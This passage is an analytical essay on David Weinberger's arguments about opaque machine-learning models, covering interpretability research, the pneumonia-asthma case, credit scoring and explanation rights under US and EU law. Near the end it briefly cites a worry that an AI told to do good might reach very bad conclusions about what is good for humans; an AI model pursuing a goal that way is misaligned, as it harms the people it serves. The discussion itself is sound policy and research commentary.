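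The first step fails for the network that learned clock arithmetic. Before Nanda and colleagues decoded it, the network was opaque but got nearly every sum right, so anyone applying Weinberger's inference would have concluded that clock arithmetic was too complex to understand. Different training settings can also give such a network a different mechanism, so some of what makes it hard to follow comes from its training rather than from clock arithmetic itself.

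The second step can fail because people decide what goes into the data. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, like any other method of generalising from examples, has to start from concepts or theory. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose work on extended minds Weinberger uses, wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that he was "not so sure" learning machines would be alien, since they would learn from what people produce. A chatbot's complexity surely reflects how people write as well as how the world is.

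The success of these models is also evidence of order. A model is useful only if it is right about cases it has not seen, and it can't be right about them unless they resemble the old ones in some way. If no position in Go resembled any other, no network could learn the game, because there are more positions than atoms in the universe. Weinberger accepts in the Aeon essay that models generalise, but says they do so in ways people often can't understand and can't apply without running the model. A pattern of veins in the retina might signal arthritis, for example, only if 50 other factors have particular values. If so, the world contains more order than people had found, in a form they can't easily use. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that the world is a black box.

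A 2018 result shows that a model's opacity tells us little about the system it predicts. Vutha, in *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?*, describes how scientists used machine learning to predict a chaotic system, one in which small changes soon have large effects, as in the weather, much further ahead than before. The program learned only from data, but the data came from a simulation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which fits on one line. Weinberger could welcome the example, since he allows that simple rules may govern an intricate world. But scientists had already learned that from chaos theory, using equations they understood.

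Hornstein objects to Weinberger's whole attitude to simplification, but his reply is not entirely fair. He presents a passage on how correlation supersedes causation as the essay's main thesis, when Weinberger was quoting it from Chris Anderson. He also thinks the essay redefines understanding as very good correlation, but Weinberger suggests that people may have to give up understanding.

These mistakes don't undermine Hornstein's main argument. Gravity works the same way on perfect spheres and irregular lumps, but its strength is much easier to measure with two spheres. A physicist who ignores the lumps is finding the truth about gravity, not hiding it. Hornstein adds that a program that matched a native speaker's judgments of sentences exactly, but by unknown means, would have no scientific value, because linguists already have native speakers and want to know how they make those judgments.

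Weinberger's Aeon essay contains something like an answer. He accepts that there are laws but denies that knowing them is enough to make sense of events in a world this complicated. As with the billiard ball, nobody could calculate exactly when a dropped coin will land without accounting for the pigeons that stir the air. Weinberger wants to understand the fall of a particular coin rather than gravity in general, which is what Hornstein wants to understand. But Weinberger also holds that an explanation need only be accurate enough for its purpose, and very few purposes require such an exact calculation.

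When the Aeon essay came out, Weinberger himself wrote in a post that he had "little sense of whether I got either the words or the ideas right" and that no reader of his drafts had fully agreed.

### Imaginary moons

Three weeks after the 2017 essay, Weinberger described another machine that, like the armillary, made good predictions from a false picture, in *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models*. Tides depend on the shapes of coasts and seabeds as well as on the moon and the sun. Lord Kelvin therefore imagined extra suns and moons in perfectly circular orbits, and adjusted them until the results matched the recorded tides. By 1914, the Americans had a machine of 15,000 parts that accounted for 37 "factors or components". Weinberger saw "a very rough analogy" with some machine learning, because the model worked but nobody could examine it to find the actual causes of the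 tide.

He remarked that he wished he knew what the 37 components were. Each is a regular wave, and the machine added them up to get the height of the water above or below its average level:

height = A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + … + A₃₇ cos(ω₃₇t + φ₃₇)

Here t is time. The speeds ω come mostly from astronomy, while the sizes A and timings φ come from measurements at each port. The main lunar wave peaks about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the main solar wave every 12 hours. Their peaks coincide about every 14.8 days, which is why the highest tides come roughly twice a month. So people can learn more about causes from this machine than Weinberger suggests.

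The post does not respond to any critic, but it bears on claims 2 and 3 in opposite ways. Sailors could know when the tide would be high from a machine based on imaginary moons, because its predictions had proved accurate, but they would have been wrong to infer that those moons existed.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts are among the best recent evidence for Weinberger. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its model predicted a storm's position five days ahead about as accurately as the leading European physics-based forecast did three and a half days ahead. The model learned from past weather, and its forecasts are checked in public against every storm within days. This record gives reliabilists very strong grounds for counting its predictions as knowledge.

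The forecasts give less support to claim 3. Scientists reconstructed much of the past weather in the training data by using a physics-based model to fill the gaps between measurements. An extra day and a half of warning is extremely valuable, but it improves on forecasts that were already good and came from laws people understand.

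## Do decisions about people need explanations?

Weinberger argues (claim 4) that society should usually govern opaque models by their results rather than by demanding explanations. A hurricane forecast only needs to be right, but someone who is denied a loan or sent home from hospital because of a model's output may also want to know why.

### Goals first, then results

In January 2018, in "Optimization over Explanation" and its shorter Wired version, Weinberger proposed that society decide what it wants from a system and what it would give up in return, then check whether the system delivers. His argument, as Quartz summarised it, was that people can only understand a model that uses few variables, whereas machine learning is valuable because it can use so many. Making a model simple enough to explain may therefore make it worse.

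Weinberger's main example is self-driving cars. Regulators and the public would first settle the priorities, such as whether safety comes before speed and whether a car should save one person if two others would die as a result. They could do this without knowing anything about neural networks. Manufacturers would then train their cars to meet those priorities, and regulators would measure the results across all the cars on the road. If too many people died, the manufacturers would have to change the cars. One unexplained crash wouldn't show that the system had failed, since no system is perfect.

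In a talk that spring, Weinberger imagined such cars cutting road deaths from 40,000 a year to 5,000. McKendrick (2018) reports in *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut* that Weinberger then supposed fully explicable cars would cut deaths only to 12,000, and asked whether people would sacrifice 5,000 lives a year for explicability. By those figures, 7,000 more people would die each year. The numbers are hypothetical, but the argument is strong, because a bereaved family may want an explanation for a crash but would much rather it had never happened.

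Human decisions are not a very high standard, either. In a May 2017 talk, according to Weinberger's blog, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked whether he should insist on being misjudged by a human judge if an AI system might be fairer.

Results can take a long time to collect, though. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that it is no more dangerous than people, the fleet therefore needs about

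3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A major change to the software could make some of that record obsolete.

Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, and deaths are easy to count, but goals for systems that judge people are harder to agree on. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 from one group would repay a loan but only 50 from the other. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve 80 and 50, which some people would call unfair. It could instead approve 65 from each group, but it would then turn away 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who wouldn't. The bank can't determine which policy is fair by measuring the results more carefully.

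Weinberger knew about this problem. In September 2018 he wrote that fairness had been a useful idea partly because it was vague, and that machine learning would force people to be specific. He expected "a big mess, but something we have to work through", and thought people would be better at being fair afterwards.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues are less hopeful. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they argue that it is presumptively illegitimate to make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Ben Green made a related point in the 2018 talk at which Weinberger questioned him. Judges also consider deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution when sentencing, so a tool that predicts only reoffending can change the purpose of sentencing without public debate. Weinberger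 could reply that he is asking for that debate, but a court would still have no way to measure whether an offender deserved his punishment.

### The asthma patients

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk is a more serious problem for claim 4, and the details differ from Weinberger's account. He wrote that the neural network "clearly indicated" the low risk and that it took a human eye to spot the error. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the error came to light in a different model. Researchers in the 1990s had trained several models on the same kind of records, including one that learned readable rules. They spotted the error only because they could read one of these rules, which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. They concluded that the neural network must have learned this too, but they couldn't see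 it there.

The neural network was the most accurate of the models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of patients, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. On another set, the network's lead was only about 0.02. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma error but worried about others they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received more care.

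A test on patients left out of the training data would not have caught the error. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same prompt care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored better. The network predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospital wanted to know who could safely do without it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) says the same pattern is useful to an insurer, who only needs to know how many patients will survive.

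Weinberger could reply that the researchers had trained the network for the wrong goal, and that he wants people to discuss goals. This is true, but they discovered the problem by reading a rule. Without that rule, they might have discovered it only after asthmatics were sent home and died.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable. It gives each patient a score for each of 46 factors and for 10 pairs of factors, then adds them up:

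risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last factor) + scores for 10 pairs

Each f is a curve or a pair of values that a doctor can inspect. The score for age, for example, is −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The score for asthma was negative, and a doctor could set it to zero or make it positive. On the second set of patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana reports that the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

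The new model also rated patients with chest pain or heart disease as lower risk, probably because they too got treatment sooner. The old rules did not include these patterns, so the researchers had missed them for about 20 years. They believe the neural network had learned them too.

### Simple models that do as well

Weinberger said in his 2018 talk, "We make AI stupider if we want to make it more explicable." Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the general idea, though she is criticizing her own field, not Weinberger. She argues that interpretable models often match opaque ones when the data consists of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or criminal record.

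One of her examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, whose full questionnaire has more than 130 items. COMPAS is a trade secret and may not be very complex, so the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. But Weinberger had heard of a similar result from FICO, whose machine-learned scores hardly differed from its handmade ones.

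Rudin thinks such results are common because a limited amount of data can't identify a single best model. Many models f will satisfy

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a difference too small to matter. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The set is often large because facts about people overlap. Borrowers who pay late also tend to owe more, so one model can rely mostly on late payments and another mostly on debt, and both will do about equally well. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes at least one model simple enough to read.

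This argument is about what is likely and doesn't prove its conclusion. It is less convincing for images and language. A single pixel, for example, means almost nothing by itself, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can recognise a face.

Rudin also objects to post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after an opaque model has given its output. This method is often a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, a lender could use it and throw the original away. If it matches the original's decisions 90 per cent of the time, an applicant can't tell whether hers is among the 10 per cent it gets wrong. Even when the two models agree, their decisions may be based on different factors.

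The Rashomon set raises another problem for judging models by their results. If two models are each right about 90 per cent of applicants but wrong about different people, they will disagree about 20 per cent of applicants. The lender cannot choose between them on accuracy, yet the choice determines whether each of those applicants gets a loan.

### The person refused credit

Andrew Jennings, the FICO executive Weinberger interviewed, explained that a lender might tell an applicant her score was low because she had paid her credit cards late eight times in the past year. She can dispute that if it is false, or try to pay on time if it is true. Knowing that the lender's model is correct for 95 per cent of applicants would not help her do either.

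Two months before "Optimization over Explanation" came out, Weinberger, Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and other colleagues published *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They found that the law tends to require an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person making it, when there is reason to suspect a mistake, and when it would be useful to know about the mistake. The explanation might give the main factors in the decision, or show whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, but it need not describe every step inside the model. They thought such explanations were generally feasible, and recommended holding AI systems to about the same standard as people for now.

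An applicant who is given reasons for a decision may still not understand it. A lender might tell her that she lost points for filling in the form in capital letters. She would then know why it refused her, but not why capital letters should matter. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argued that the law should also look at how people built the model, including their choice of data and goals. They were writing about regulation generally, not about Weinberger. He could accept much of their argument, because the people who chose the data can explain their choice even if nobody can explain the network.

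American law already gives rejected credit applicants a right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must give an applicant the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that her score was too low, and the rules make no exception for complex models. But the official commentary allows a lender to cite, for example, "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her. One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to pick the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

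European law goes further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the explanation might be adequate if it showed how far changes to the customer's personal data would have altered the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

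A lender could give this kind of explanation even for an opaque model by running the application again with two late payments instead of eight and reporting the new result. Unlike an explanation based on a simplified imitation, this one would be true of the model that made the decision. It would still be incomplete, since many other changes might also have reversed the refusal and the lender could choose which to mention. But neither this ruling nor the American rules require a lender to replace its model with a less accurate one, so requiring explanations may sacrifice far less here than in Weinberger's example of the cars.

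Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions based on systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless other EU law already provides it. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, including the rules that define such systems, so the new right may have little effect before then.

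### Explanations that don't help

Some legal scholars share Weinberger's doubts about a general demand for explanations. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the usual methods of explaining AI often can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, justify blaming anyone for it or help people plan what to do. In a 2021 article in Science, they and two colleagues called the apparent benefit of post hoc explanations "fool's gold".

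Rudin agrees with them about post hoc explanations. But she concludes that important decisions call for interpretable models, while Weinberger concludes that society can often do without explanations. Her conclusion is more persuasive when an interpretable model is just as accurate, but gives less guidance when even the best one is clearly less accurate.

Shortly before Weinberger made his proposal, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation could put the burden of policing algorithms on individuals, who rarely have the time or expertise for it. They preferred measures such as requiring organisations to assess the risks of a system before using it. A loan applicant who gets an explanation may notice that the lender has her payment history wrong, but she can't tell from it whether the lender refuses women more often than men.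 Finding that out requires comparing results for many applicants, as Weinberger wants.

### Bias and human oversight

Such comparisons reveal only what people think to look for. Weinberger admitted this in his May 2017 blog post, *Indistinguishable from prejudice*. He wrote that engineers can correct a system when they see it recommending only white men for jobs, but asked whether anyone was counting how many books by people of colour Amazon recommends. In a footnote, he suggested that people may not care whether a model for evaluating tax laws learned from prejudiced data, if the resulting law treats taxpayers fairly. This is an early version of claim 4, which he made eight months later, and it depends on somebody checking how the law treats taxpayers. In a 2019 article for Harvard Business Review, he added that a system may find biased patterns too subtle for even well-meaning people to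 notice.

The February 2018 post that recommended "tools other than transparency" did not name any, but Weinberger suggested two in *A Plea for Inexplicability*. Engineers can adjust a model's settings until its results are fairer, even if they don't know why the change works. They can also run counterfactual tests, changing one detail of a case, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the result changes. These tests can reveal some kinds of bias without examining how the model works, but they can miss others because a model that doesn't use sex may still use job history or shopping habits as a substitute for it.

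Weinberger has never opposed all explanations. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *how technology affects our ideas* (2019), he said that "of course" people will sometimes want AI to be understandable, but that "transparency is a tool, not an end in itself". On the Plutopia News Network podcast in February 2026, he mentioned the fear that an AI system told to do only good might reach "very bad conclusions about what's good for humans", but said he couldn't evaluate that risk. If the risk is real, choosing the right goal would not be enough, because a system could still misinterpret it.

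A month later, in KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, Weinberger called it "immensely valuable" to have a specialist check an AI system's diagnoses, because even a very accurate system can make a catastrophic mistake. This is a useful addition to claim 4, but a specialist who sees only a risk score may not know what to check.

He expects people to move beyond such checks towards something more like a conversation. In his example, a family planning a trip to Mexico City tells the AI that one child hates crowds and another likes science fiction. The family members work out what they want from the trip as the AI's suggestions improve. This is a more flexible way to set goals than having society fix them in advance, but it suits people using a system better than people it is used to judge. An applicant for credit usually has no part in the lender's conversation with its model.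 She learns only the result, and she can say little in response without knowing the reason for it.
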